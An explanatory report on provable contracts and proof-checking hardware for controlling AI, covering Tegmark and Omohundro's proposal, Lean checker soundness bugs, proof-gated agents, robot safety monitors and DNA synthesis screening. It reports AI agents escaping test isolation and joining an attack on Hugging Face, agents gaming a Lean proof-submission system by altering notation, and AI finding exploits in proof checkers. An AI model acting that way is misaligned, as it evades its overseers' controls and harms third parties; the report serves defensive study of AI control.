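# Provable contracts and proof-checking hardware for enforcing AI safety

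## What is proposed, and the ideas it rests on

A provable contract is secure hardware or software that carries out an action only if given a mathematical proof that the action meets a written rule. The physicist Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who runs Beneficial AI Research, proposed such contracts in September 2023 as a way to control AI systems more capable than people. Under their plan, a robot, a DNA synthesizer or an AI chip could take commands from anyone, including an untrusted AI, because it would act only on commands with a valid proof. The plan combines formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs, with cryptography and tamper-resistant chips.

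*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) illustrates the proposal with an attack scenario from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. A terrorist group wants to release a deadly virus over a crowded area. It uses an AI to design the virus's DNA and protein shell and write out the manufacturing steps, hires a chemistry lab to make the virus, spreads it with AI-controlled drones, and then promotes its message through AI-run social media accounts. Under the proposal, the group would be blocked at every stage. The design software would output a molecule only with a proof that it is safe for humans. The chips in the data centre would run only AI programs that have a safety certificate, and factories would sell only chips that perform this check. The synthesizer and the drones would stay idle until they received their own proofs, and the social media accounts would need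 proof that a human is behind them.

### Specifications, proofs and checkers

A specification is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what a system must or must not do. Some are easy to write, such as Tegmark and Omohundro's example that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. "This molecule is safe for humans" is harder to formalize because it requires a mathematical account of how a DNA sequence leads to disease, and biologists don't have a complete one. The virus example therefore depends on a specification that nobody can yet write in full.

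A formal proof is a string of symbols in which every step follows by a fixed rule from agreed axioms or earlier steps. A proof checker is a small program or circuit that checks whether each step obeys the rules. It does not have to find the proof or understand why it works.

Finding a proof is much harder than checking it, and the whole proposal depends on that gap. Tegmark and Omohundro treat proof-finding as a search through candidate strings, whose number grows exponentially with their length. They explain that splitting a problem into parts makes the search much smaller. If finding a proof of length 2*n* means searching 2^(2*n*) candidates, finding two separate proofs of length *n* means searching only 2^*n* + 2^*n*. With *n* = 20, that is about two million candidates instead of a trillion. The checker reads the finished string only once. For MetaMath, a simple formal language for mathematics,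 they cite a checker written in 300 lines of Python whose running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. In his December talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) compared checking a proof to confirming that an object is a needle after somebody else has searched the haystack.

The prover can therefore be anyone. An AI may write both the program and the proof, as long as it does not write the checker. The method can still be used on problems that no algorithm can solve in general. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which applies the idea to the software tools that AI agents use, points out that a checker can still verify a proof of one particular case.

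The proposal's weakness in 2023 was that AI could not yet find hard proofs reliably. That has changed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran several checkers written by different people in different programming languages. Two of these checkers have themselves been formally proved, relative to set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof.

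The volunteers also copied the statement of the hypothesis into a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement. This precaution matters for provable contracts because a checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. The Riemann hypothesis already had a correct statement, which experts had vetted and mathematicians had worked with for more than 160 years. Nobody has given a rule for drones or synthesizers that kind of scrutiny.

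Whether a proof can be checked quickly enough also depends on the proof and the time available. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran a shortened version of 76,000 lines through six checkers, which took five hours. Proofs about a single machine command should be far shorter, but a drone in flight has very little time to check them. Tegmark and Omohundro answer that an operating system can record which proofs it has checked, so that each program needs only one check. That helps with software that runs repeatedly, but is less useful for a synthesizer that receives a new sequence with every order.

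Provable contracts can also check other kinds of evidence, such as digital signatures. A digital signature is a number that the holder of a secret key computes from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. A regulator could sign a licence for a program, and a chip could check the signature before running the program. The signature would show who approved the program, but not whether the program is safe.

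A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A company could use one to show that its program satisfies a rule while keeping the program secret. In the 2025 essay *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro also values zero-knowledge systems because many of them compress a very long proof into a very short certificate, which moves most of the work from the device to the prover. Omohundro notes that some systems called zero-knowledge hide nothing and only make proofs short. Most of these certificates can be trusted only on the assumption that certain computations are too hard for the prover, whereas an ordinary proof is valid however capable the prover is.

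### The five definitions

Tegmark and Omohundro build their scheme from five terms.

| Term | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provably compliant system | A system that provably meets certain formal specifications | Hardware, software, a social arrangement or a mixture |
| Provably compliant hardware | Physical hardware that operates under a provable contract | A lock that opens only for the correct key; a plane that cannot fly into buildings |
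| Proof-carrying code | Software that comes with a formal proof that running it satisfies certain specifications | The only kind of program that a compliant AI chip would run |
| Provable contract | Secure hardware that controls an action by checking its compliance with a formal specification | A gate on a drone, a chip or a chemical synthesizer |
| Provable meta-contract | Secure hardware that controls how people create and update other provable contracts | A voting rule for changing a contract |

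Proof-carrying code is the oldest of the five. George Necula introduced it in the late 1990s to prove modest properties, such as that a program never confuses one type of data with another. The provable contract extends the smart contract, a program on a blockchain that moves cryptocurrency when set conditions are met. The programmer of a smart contract has to specify what happens in every situation, but a provable contract, as Omohundro describes it, specifies only the constraint. The participants choose their own actions and supply the proofs, and the contract executes an action if and only if its proof passes. This report uses "proof gate" to mean the point between a command and its effect where the proof is checked.

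Tegmark and Omohundro overstate the result when they compare it to a law of nature. They write that compliant hardware could no more run forbidden code than the universe could contain a perpetual motion machine, and that compliance would not depend on fear of a court. But perpetual motion is physically impossible, while a chip that runs forbidden code is not. A compliant chip does not run such code because somebody built it that way, and anyone with the right tools can try to rebuild it. Tegmark and Omohundro recognize this risk. They accept that an attacker who uses enough energy can probably destroy any device, and they want the hardware to erase its secret keys when it detects interference, so that the attacker is left with a chip that no longer works and gains no control.

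### The AI as adversary

All this effort makes sense only if, as Tegmark and Omohundro assume, the AI or a person using it is trying to defeat the controls and can hack at least as well as the best human hackers. Under that assumption, safety must not depend on the AI's goals. Training a model to behave well may still be worthwhile, but it cannot guarantee safety, because someone else can retrain an openly available model to behave badly.

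A proof can be about the AI program itself or about each action the AI requests. Tegmark and Omohundro think neural networks are too messy for the first kind of proof, and they expect powerful deployed programs to be mostly conventional code that AI has written or extracted from a trained network. The leading systems of 2026 are still neural networks. The second kind is more practical today, and it works even if nobody understands the AI.

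Their paper's subtitle calls provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can think about as well as a human). The argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem: a statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, some way to violate it must exist, and a capable adversary may find it. This is right for a mathematical description of a computer, but it is of little help to an engineer, because the proof that must exist may be one that goes through the states one at a time, and a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 of them. Failing to find a proof is therefore weak evidence of a flaw. An attacker can also use physical effects that the description leaves out.

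The assumption of a hostile AI looked more speculative in 2023 than it does now. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents got around the isolation of their test environments to communicate, and that some 700 of them joined an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Enforcement outside the model is now under active discussion because of this incident.

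Tegmark and Omohundro also helped to write *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a broader framework in which hardware has a smaller part. The framework requires a world model (a mathematical description of how the AI affects its surroundings), a safety specification, and a verifier that shows the AI meets the specification relative to the model. The AI's output must pass the verifier before it is used. Hardware matters because attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the machines they ran on. The paper therefore calls for simple compliant parts, such as sensors and processors, from which engineers can assemble larger ones. Its early targets include synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, a much more modest goal than proving a molecule safe, and AI chips that work only in permitted places or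 for a limited time. It also proposes monitoring the AI while it runs and switching to a backup system if the world model turns out to be wrong. The paper calculates that if the model errs with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, a proof relative to it holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. For an error rate of one in a thousand over a thousand steps, this lower bound is only about 37%.

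### Why not liability or human approval

The threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to make products that don't injure people. Omohundro thinks this approach is workable for today's AI but will fail for AGI. A court has to know whose system did the damage, and an AI that can break into computers can erase the records that would show it. People have downloaded Meta's open Llama models more than a billion times and can retrain them on consumer video cards, so the origin of a harmful agent may be untraceable. In an online discussion, Omohundro concluded that punishment after the fact does not deter people who can release such agents anonymously.

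In the essay, Omohundro also rejects the proposal by the G7 and others to keep a "human in the loop" who approves the AI's actions. He argues that people think too slowly and take in too little information to control such a system, and that whoever gives approval becomes a target for bribery, blackmail and manipulation. He instead proposes "Humans-Define-the-Loop", in which people set the rules in advance and machines enforce them.

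The case against liability is convincing for anonymous agents and for harms so large that no company could pay for them. It is weaker for a firm that sells AI under its own name and has assets to lose. Omohundro himself describes signed records of origin for models and content, which would let courts assign blame on the part of the internet that requires such records. He also says that provable contracts will have to fit into the legal system. If the rules are written in advance, an attacker who can no longer profit from bribing or blackmailing a synthesizer's operator has every reason to target the people who write its specification.

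### What has to hold

Tegmark and Omohundro say that people need to understand only the specification and the proof checker. That is nearly true for a mathematical theorem, but for a machine in a laboratory, people need to understand the whole trusted computing base, which is security engineers' term for everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold.

In the synthesizer example, the checker must reject every invalid proof, and its specification must exclude the viruses that people are worried about. There must be no way to reach the device's pumps and reagents without passing the proof gate. The chip that runs the checker must withstand tampering by an owner with physical access and plenty of time, and the factory must have made the chip that the engineers verified, with nothing added. Outsiders need evidence of what the machine is running, which a device can supply through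 remote attestation, a signed statement about its own hardware and software. Nobody must be able to capture the authority that can change the rules or steal its keys.

The last requirement is coverage, because a group that can buy an old synthesizer without a proof gate does not need to defeat a new one. Tegmark and Omohundro would begin with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then move on to AI chips and the factories that make them. Even that is a lot of equipment, and *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, a follow-up from August 2024, expects replacing today's insecure hardware to be a much larger job than replacing its software.

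## How a device checks a proof before it acts

The owners of a proof gate first write a specification and store it in the device. An untrusted party then sends a command or a program, together with a proof. The device uses the specification and the command to work out which statement needs proving, and its proof checker tests whether the proof establishes that statement. The action runs only if the proof passes. The device has to work out the statement itself because a sender who chose it could send a valid proof of something irrelevant.

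George Necula and Peter Lee tried proof checking in 1996 on packet filters, small programs that sort network traffic inside the kernel, the core of an operating system. Linux runs descendants of these filters, called eBPF programs. Before loading one, the kernel analyses it to check that it stays within its own memory, but the analysis is crude and rejects some safe programs. Two research systems therefore let the kernel accept a proof of safety when its own analysis fails.

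Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, work through an example. A program has 800 bytes of space. It writes *u* bytes, then at most 800 − *u* more directly after them, so it can never overrun. The kernel tracks each number separately. It calculates that the second write starts somewhere between 0 and 800 and is up to 800 bytes long, so it might end at byte 1,600, and the kernel rejects the program. The kernel then writes down the condition

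*P* ∧ ¬*C*

where *P* says that *u* lies between 0 and 800, and *C* says that the second write ends by byte 800. If *P* and "not *C*" contradict each other, the write is safe for every value of *u*. A solver outside the kernel finds the contradiction and returns a proof of 33 steps, which takes up 852 bytes. Most of the steps deal with conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers, and the heart of the proof is the cancellation of *u* in *u* + (800 − *u*). Nobody has to trust the solver.

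Everyone has to trust the checker. One of the two systems used a checker of about 5,000 lines of C, in which Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs. For some kinds of proof step, the checker accepted whatever conclusion the sender had written. Cai and colleagues forged proofs that would have let unsafe programs into the kernel. They then wrote a replacement, Keel, and proved in Lean that it accepts a proof only if the condition is contradictory. They also proved that its running time grows only in proportion to the size of its input, so an attacker cannot stall the kernel with a small proof that takes a very long time to check. Keel is 1.3 times as fast as the checker it replaces. Its users still have to trust the C compiler and the Linux code that works out the condition.

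### Which rules a gate can enforce

In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that can only watch a program run and stop it can enforce only safety properties. These are rules for which every violation shows up in some finite stretch of behaviour and cannot be undone by anything that happens later. "The synthesizer never makes a sequence on this list" is a safety property, because making one listed sequence breaks the rule permanently. "The synthesizer eventually completes every order" is not, because an unfinished order might still be completed later, so the monitor can never detect a violation.

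Adding a deadline makes the requirement a safety property. If every order must be completed or cancelled within 30 days, anyone can see a violation on day 31. To enforce the deadline, the gate must be able to act itself, such as by cancelling the order and refunding the money on day 29. It can then guarantee that each order is completed or cancelled on time, but not that the customer gets the DNA.

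A monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule is a safety property, but that alone is not enough. A car accelerating towards a wall doesn't break a rule against crashing until it hits the wall, when it is too late for stopping the program to help. The monitor therefore has to identify which earlier actions would make the crash unavoidable. A proof gate shifts that work to whoever requests the acceleration, who must prove that it cannot lead to a crash.

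A gate also controls only what passes through it. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, apply this point to the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The agents got out through the package registry, which supplied them with software and had limited internet access. Engineers can check that every route out of a system has a gate if they can list all the routes. Otherwise, they need to prove that there is no route besides the ones they know about.

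### A proof gate for AI agents

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* describes a complete gate for AI agents that book, pay and send documents on someone's behalf. In its main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract caps spending at 2,000 euros including fees, allows the passport to go only to the consulate, and requires every hotel to be rated at least 7 by an AI model that both sides chose in advance. The agency's agent runs inside a program called the Airlock, which holds the passport and a 300-euro payment for the agency.

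Every tool that the agent can use comes with a model *D* of its effects. *D*(*i*, *s*, *s′*) means that a call with input *i*, starting from state *s*, might pass through state *s′*. *C*(*s*) means that state *s* obeys the contract. The agent sees only part of the state, so it has to consider every state *s* that obeys the contract and fits what it sees. For each of them it must prove

∃*s′* *D*(*i*, *s*, *s′*)  and  ∀*s′* (*D*(*i*, *s*, *s′*) → *C*(*s′*)).

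The right-hand part requires that everything that could happen during the call obeys the contract. The left-hand part rules out calls for which the model lists no outcomes. Without it, "every outcome obeys the contract" would be trivially true for such calls, and the agent could make them even though the model gives no information about them.

Finding and checking a proof takes time, and prices and messages change meanwhile. The Airlock therefore keeps running its own control step, which waits, corrects a problem or winds up the contract. The agent states how many control steps its proof allows for, and the Airlock refuses the call if more have run.

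When the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, the call fails because the agent can't prove that the hotel has the required rating. If an email tricks the agent into trying to send the passport to a stranger, that call also fails for lack of proof. The Airlock doesn't have to detect the bribe or the trick. It is also more flexible than a fixed policy. A limit of 600 euros a night would keep the trip within budget, but it would forbid a trip with one night at 900 euros and two at 500, which also fits the budget. The Airlock allows that trip if the agent supplies the proofs.

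The central theorem is that the contract's rules hold at every instant from start to close, whatever the agent is and whatever it requests. The proof is by induction. The contract starts in a state that obeys the rules, and every later operation is either a control step, which the designers proved safe beforehand, or a call with its own proof. Each operation therefore leaves the contract in a permitted state. The full guarantee depends on seven assumptions.

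| Assumption | What it requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | Every statement with an accepted proof is true | The checker has a bug |
| Coverage | The models include everything that can change during an operation | A price moves faster than the model allows |
| Control | The contract starts in a permitted state, and control steps keep it there | Too little money is left to shut down running jobs |
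| Execution integrity | The call that runs is the call that the Airlock checked | Somebody swaps the input after the check |
| Fidelity | The records stay true of the world | A hotel cancels a room that the records list as held |
| Adequacy | Obeying the rules is enough to be safe | The contract asks for a flight and a hotel, but not for matching dates |
| Isolation | The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent has its own way into the mailbox |

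None of these is about the agent's intentions, as Tegmark and Omohundro wanted. But coverage, fidelity and adequacy are claims about hotels, banks and the wishes of the family, which a checker can't settle. The definitions and theorems have been checked in Lean, but the design has no track record. There are no measurements yet of whether agents can find the proofs in time, or whether people can write contracts that express what they mean.

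### Signed records that go by the name of proof

Some schemes from 2026 use "proof" to mean something quite different. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) attaches a certificate to each action an AI agent takes. The certificate records who authorised the action, who approved it, what the system assumed at the time, and enough evidence to replay the decision. Wang acknowledges that on some platforms this record arrives only after the action, too late to prevent it.

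The system in *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) comes closer to a gate. A gateway signs a decision to allow or deny each step, and every log entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, which makes later tampering detectable. In one example, the gateway lets an agent look up share prices but not place an order. The prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds to a minimal task. In tests, it rejected records that the experimenters had altered and actions that had bypassed the gateway.

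These records show that somebody with authority permitted a step, but not that the step was harmless. If the gateway's policy allows hotel bookings and an unexpected fee pushes the family over its budget, the record will still be valid. Some actions may also never enter the log. Rhodes and Kang reduce this problem by giving the necessary passwords and keys only to the component that carries out approved actions. Signed records take few resources to produce, and they would help a court work out who was responsible. On a DNA synthesizer, though, they would amount to a licence check, and the safety of the sequence would depend on the judgement of whoever issued the licence.

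### How far the checker can be trusted

The Metamath checkers that Tegmark and Omohundro had in mind are a few hundred lines long, short enough for one person to read in full. Lean has a richer language and a more complicated checker, called the kernel. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a report on a collaboration that used Lean to settle many algebra problems, explains that a soundness bug lets somebody prove the statement "False", from which every other statement follows. A proof gate whose checker had one such bug could be made to admit any command.

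Lean's developers fixed at least five soundness bugs between July and September 2026, and AI helped people find or exploit all of them. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). A few days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a problem about sequences of whole numbers, and the kernel accepted it even though it was bogus. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False" and reported it on 28 July, and a fix followed within an hour, according to the developers' account quoted by the forum user skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. OpenAI's internal models then found three more routes to "False", which the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes. One of them worked only on machines with at least 18 gigabytes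 of free memory, where an attacker could make a counter overflow.

The usual remedy is to use several independent checkers, as the volunteers did for the Riemann hypothesis. If all of them must accept the same statement, one sound checker is enough to make the arrangement sound. This protects well against accidents, but less well against an attacker who can study all the checkers and write a proof that exploits their flaws. An independent checker called nanoda did not have the bug that Kumar exploited in July, but the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) reports that it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. In September, nanoda turned out to share one of the three flaws that OpenAI had found.

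Software around the kernel can also mislead people. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof with Lean's marks of approval beside it. The kernel's logic was sound, but a function for cutting up strings had a flaw. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* mentions that AI agents have used another trick on a system for submitting Lean proofs, changing the notation so that a statement that looked hard stood for a trivial one. The Airlock is meant to avoid this by building the statement from its own definitions, in the kernel's language.

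Even a fix that is ready within an hour can't be applied to a checker etched into a chip. If the checker accepts updates, whoever signs them has power over the device. Both problems are reasons to keep the checker small and the language of proofs narrow, as in Keel, where 50 rules are enough. They are also reasons to prove the checker itself correct, which some teams have done down to the machine code.

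### The bet on AI provers

In 2023, this approach depended on future improvements in theorem proving. Tegmark and Omohundro reported that the best system could prove 82.6% of the theorems in Metamath's library. They also pointed out that verifying a single small operating system, seL4, had taken people enormous effort, and that their plan needed AI to do such work quickly and in bulk.

The prediction that AI could find the proofs has come true. The Riemann hypothesis is the famous example, but an operating system called xv6 is closer to what a secure device needs. It is a small teaching system that was not designed to be verified. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level to verify the xv6* (2026) describes how AI agents helped to verify its whole kernel, down to the bytes that the processor runs. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code, and the proof has about 1.6 million,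 or about 240 for each line of code. The work took 102 days from the first idea and found 11 bugs in xv6.

The number of lines in a proof is a poor guide to how long it takes to check. The full proof of the Riemann hypothesis is more than 200 times as long as the version that took five hours to check, but volunteers certified it within a day. Checking time also depends on the computers and on how much calculation each line requires. A device can spend hours on a program that it checks once, but not on every command, so it makes sense to do the long proof in advance and leave only a short one for each command. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* does this with reusable modules. Somebody proves once how much a payment tool can charge, and an agent that wants to pay then needs only some arithmetic.

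People still have to decide what AI provers should prove. The xv6 theorem, for example, guarantees only what its statement says, which is less than "xv6 has no bugs". An AI can also use its proving skill against the proof checker, as the bugs in Lean's kernel show. An AI that can find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis can also look for a proof of "False" that the checker wrongly accepts.

### Does a missing proof mean a flaw?

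In their "only path" argument, Tegmark and Omohundro use Gödel's completeness theorem and the finiteness of computers to conclude that a system with no safety proof has a flaw, which a powerful AI may well find. Each step needs a qualification, and some of these qualifications are serious.

In Gödel's completeness theorem, a "model" is any mathematical structure that satisfies the axioms, and some models contain "numbers" larger than every ordinary whole number. If a safety property has no proof, then by this theorem it fails in at least one model, but the violation might occur only after a "number" of steps that no real machine could reach. For example, an ideal machine with unlimited memory could search for a contradiction in the axioms of mathematics and open a valve if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the valve never opens, so there is nothing to exploit. But by Gödel's second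 incompleteness theorem, those axioms can't prove that the machine is safe.

Real computers have finitely many states, which solves this problem by guaranteeing that a proof exists, but that proof may have to check the states one at a time, making it impossibly long. Kang and Kim conclude that for anyone defending a real computer, finitely many states are in practice no different from infinitely many.

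Usable proofs avoid listing every state by using an invariant, a property that is true at the start, stays true after every step and rules out the harm. In the travel contract, committed spending starts at zero, and no permitted booking takes it above 2,000 euros. Together, these facts show that spending stays within the limit on every trip, however many bookings it involves. Gödel's theorem doesn't settle whether a given system has an invariant short enough to be useful.

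Failure to find a proof is even less informative. Kang and Kim prove that any computer search for proofs, with any computable rule for when to give up, will give up on infinitely many statements that do have proofs. This applies to every AI prover. A better prover finds more proofs, but its failure to find one doesn't show that none exists. A proof gate refuses the command whether no proof exists or the prover merely failed to find one. This is reasonable wherever doing nothing is safe, but the refusal isn't evidence that the command was dangerous.

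The next step, from "a violation exists" to "an attacker may well find it", is false for much of the cryptography on which provable contracts depend. A digital signature is a finite string of bits, so a string that forges the regulator's signature exists, and somebody could in principle guess it. The statement "no input from an outsider will pass the signature check" is therefore strictly false and has no proof. People rely on signatures anyway, because finding a forgery would take far longer than any attacker has. Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme relies on signatures too, so it contains violations that they have good reason to tolerate.

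The last gap lies between the mathematical description and the device. Kang and Kim point out that even with a proof, four things can go wrong: the checker may be unsound, the axioms may be inconsistent, the definitions may not capture what people mean by safety, and the description may not match the system as built. Of these, only inconsistent axioms are a remote worry. While verifying xv6, the team found a bug in the formal processor description that their proof relied on.

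A more modest version of the argument still holds. Testing covers only the cases somebody tried, and only a proof also covers the untried ones that an adversary would search for. Kang and Kim agree, and advise engineers to design a system around its safety proof instead of building it first and proving it safe afterwards. The xv6 result suggests that AI has made proving an existing system less impractical than it used to be. But a proof covers only the cases included in the description of the system, so the "only path" claim is most convincing for pure software, where that description can be nearly complete. The claim is much weaker for a drone or a synthesizer, whose description has to include wind, pumps and living cells.

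## Robots, vehicles and laboratory machines that refuse unproved commands

A gate can look up the travel contract's records in a computer, but it has to measure a moving machine, which keeps moving while the gate decides. A gate on a motor or a brake therefore repeats its check, often ten or more times a second. Each time, it reads the sensors, takes the command that an untrusted controller proposes, and uses a model of motion to work out every state the machine could reach before the next check. A state counts as safe only if a fallback that engineers verified beforehand, such as braking, would still work from it. If all the reachable states are safe, the gate sends the command to the motor. Otherwise, it runs the fallback.

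### A car approaching a wall

Suppose a car is travelling at *v* = 10 m/s towards a wall, and an AI asks to accelerate at *A* = 2 m/s² for the *T* = 0.1 seconds until the next check. The brakes can slow the car at *B* = 5 m/s². In that tenth of a second the car would cover

*vT* + ½*AT*² = 1.01 m

and reach 10.2 m/s. Stopping from that speed would take another

(*v* + *AT*)² / 2*B* = 10.40 m.

The gate therefore passes the command only if the wall is at least 11.41 m away. At 11 m it brakes instead, and the car stops after 10 m, one metre from the wall.

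The proof that this always works uses an invariant, like the proof for the travel contract. If *d* is the distance to the wall, the invariant is *v*² ≤ 2*Bd*, meaning the car can still stop in time. Braking preserves it, and so does any acceleration that the gate allows. After the gate allows the car to accelerate at 12 m, the car is 10.99 m from the wall and moving at 10.2 m/s. Accelerating again and then stopping would take 11.85 m, so the gate brakes, and the car stops 0.59 m short of the wall. Engineers prove this once for all speeds and distances. Each check then takes only a line of arithmetic, which even a drone in flight has time to do.

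Now suppose that it rains. The gate still assumes braking of 5 m/s² and still passes the command at 12 m.

| Actual braking | Distance needed | What happens at 12 m |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 11.41 m | The car stops 0.59 m short |
| 4 m/s² | 14.02 m | The car hits the wall at 4.0 m/s |
| 2.5 m/s² | 21.82 m | The car hits the wall at 7.0 m/s |

The proof is valid in every row, but brakes just over 5% weaker than assumed are enough to cause a collision. Refusing the command may not prevent one. At 11 m on the wettest road, a car that brakes immediately still hits the wall at 6.7 m/s. The laws of physics don't guarantee how well a tyre grips a particular road, although Tegmark described the aim in the December 2023 talk as making harm impossible according to those laws. The engineers could write a braking rate of 2.5 m/s² into the proof, but the gate would then forbid the commanded acceleration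 within 21.8 m of any obstacle, even on a dry road.

Unlike the wall, other road users move, and a gate that allowed for everything they might do would hardly let the car move. In 2017 the driver-assistance company Mobileye published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that assumes other people behave reasonably. Near a pedestrian, for example, the car must always be able to react and brake while staying at least 50 cm away. The rules are meant to guarantee that the car won't cause a crash, not that it will never be in one. Critics object that real pedestrians don't keep to the assumptions. Omohundro has pointed out that criminals could use self-driving cars to deliver explosives or block roads, and a rule about stopping distances doesn't prevent either.

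### Simplex, ModelPlex and VeriPhy

Engineers had built gates of this kind long before 2023. In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, in which a complicated controller runs the machine and a simple, well-understood one serves as a backup. Engineers work out a region of positions and speeds from which the simple controller can always recover. For many machines they find this region using a quantity, similar to energy, that keeps falling while the simple controller is running. A switch transfers control to the simple controller before the machine can leave the region. The proof covers only the simple controller and the switch, so the complicated controller can be anything, including an AI.

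Sha's standard demonstration was a pole balanced on a moving cart. The US Air Force has used a similar switching system in F-16 fighters since 2014. When a jet is about to hit the ground, software takes over, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. This is good evidence for the switching idea, but confidence in the F-16 system comes mostly from testing, not from a machine-checked proof.

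ModelPlex, which Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, addresses the problem that a real machine may not behave as its model predicts, for example when a car brakes on a wet road. It starts with a model made of a control program and differential equations, and a proof that the modelled machine is safe. From the model it derives a formula that the machine can evaluate while running to check whether the model could have gone from the last measured state to the present one. Other formulas check the controller's choice before it takes effect, and check that limited disturbances can't cause harm before the next cycle. Mitsch and Platzer proved that the safety proof carries over to the real machine as long as these checks succeed. They evaluated the method on mathematical case studies, not on a vehicle.

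In the braking example, the car should lose 0.5 m/s between checks. If it loses only 0.25 m/s, the monitor can detect within a tenth of a second that the model is wrong. That warning is useful when the driver first touches the brakes on a wet morning with nothing ahead, but it comes too late to avoid a wall twelve metres away.

VeriPhy (2018), by Brandon Bohrer and colleagues including Mitsch and Platzer, extends the guarantee to machine code. The formulas assume exact numbers, but a processor rounds, so VeriPhy calculates with intervals that are certain to contain the exact value. It then translates the result with CakeML, a compiler that has been proved correct. The team ran the code on a small commodity robot that had to avoid hitting an obstacle while moving in a straight line. In 2019 Bohrer and colleagues extended the method to vehicles that follow a route in two dimensions, but tested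 that version only in a simulator.

Recent work applies the same ideas to controllers that learn. In late 2024 Samuel Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer analysed a small neural network that tells aircraft to climb or descend to avoid each other. They proved it safe in some scenarios and mapped the situations in which its advice could lead to a collision. In 2025 Yanbing Mao, Yihao Cai and Sha published Real-DRL, which builds on Simplex and is designed for robots that learn while operating. When the robot nears the edge of its safe region, a controller based on a physical model takes over, and the learning program then trains on what that controller did. The controller updates its model as conditions change, which partly addresses problems such as the wet road. The team ran the system on a real four-legged robot. The safety guarantee still depends on the updated model being accurate enough.

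### What the gate knows about the world

The gate in the braking example needs two measurements, distance and speed. If the distance sensor may be wrong by up to 0.5 m, a reading of 12 m means the wall could be 11.5 m away, and the command is still safe. If the error could be 0.6 m, the gate has to refuse the command. An error in speed matters more, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car actually moving at 10.5 m/s needs 12.51 m to stop, so if the speed reading is 5% too low, the gate passes a command that causes a crash.

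An automatic safety function can be dangerous when it acts on a false sensor reading, as happened on the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft's MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was close to stalling, and it relied on one such sensor at a time. False readings contributed to crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. A proof that the software responded correctly to its input would not have prevented these deaths, because the input was wrong.

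Tegmark and Omohundro recognised this dependence and made "provably valid sensors" one of the challenge problems in their 2023 paper. They point out that somebody might hack a single video camera and alter its stream. They propose comparing several sensors, calculating how reliable the combination is, and having sensors sign their readings.

Using several sensors greatly reduces errors when their failures are independent. If each of three sensors fails once in a thousand readings, two or more will fail together about three times in a million. But fog affects every camera on a car at once, and an attacker who finds a flaw in one sensor can use it against every sensor of the same model. A signature shows which camera sent a picture, but not whether the camera was pointing at a real scene or a photograph. These measures limit the error under stated assumptions about the attacker, so "provably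 valid" is too strong a term for what they offer.

### The DNA synthesizer

A DNA synthesizer can safely do nothing as a fallback and doesn't have to act within a tenth of a second, but its specification is difficult to write.

A list of pathogens is an easy specification to check orders against. Suppose no stretch of 50 letters in an order may match any stretch of a listed pathogen's sequence. An order of 1,000 letters has 951 such stretches, and the machine can look up each of them itself, so the customer doesn't have to prove anything about the sequence. The proof must instead show that the machine checks every order.

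Commercial DNA suppliers already screen orders in a similar way. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, compare orders with databases of regulated pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. Their software looks for similar sequences as well as identical ones. Experts then examine the orders it flags, because dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless ones. A 2024 US framework requires federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen, and a May 2025 executive order called for revising it.

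A machine proved to enforce a list of banned sequences would still make dangerous sequences that the list misses. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening programs often missed them. They worked only on computers and made none of the proteins. After software makers issued patches, the programs caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work.

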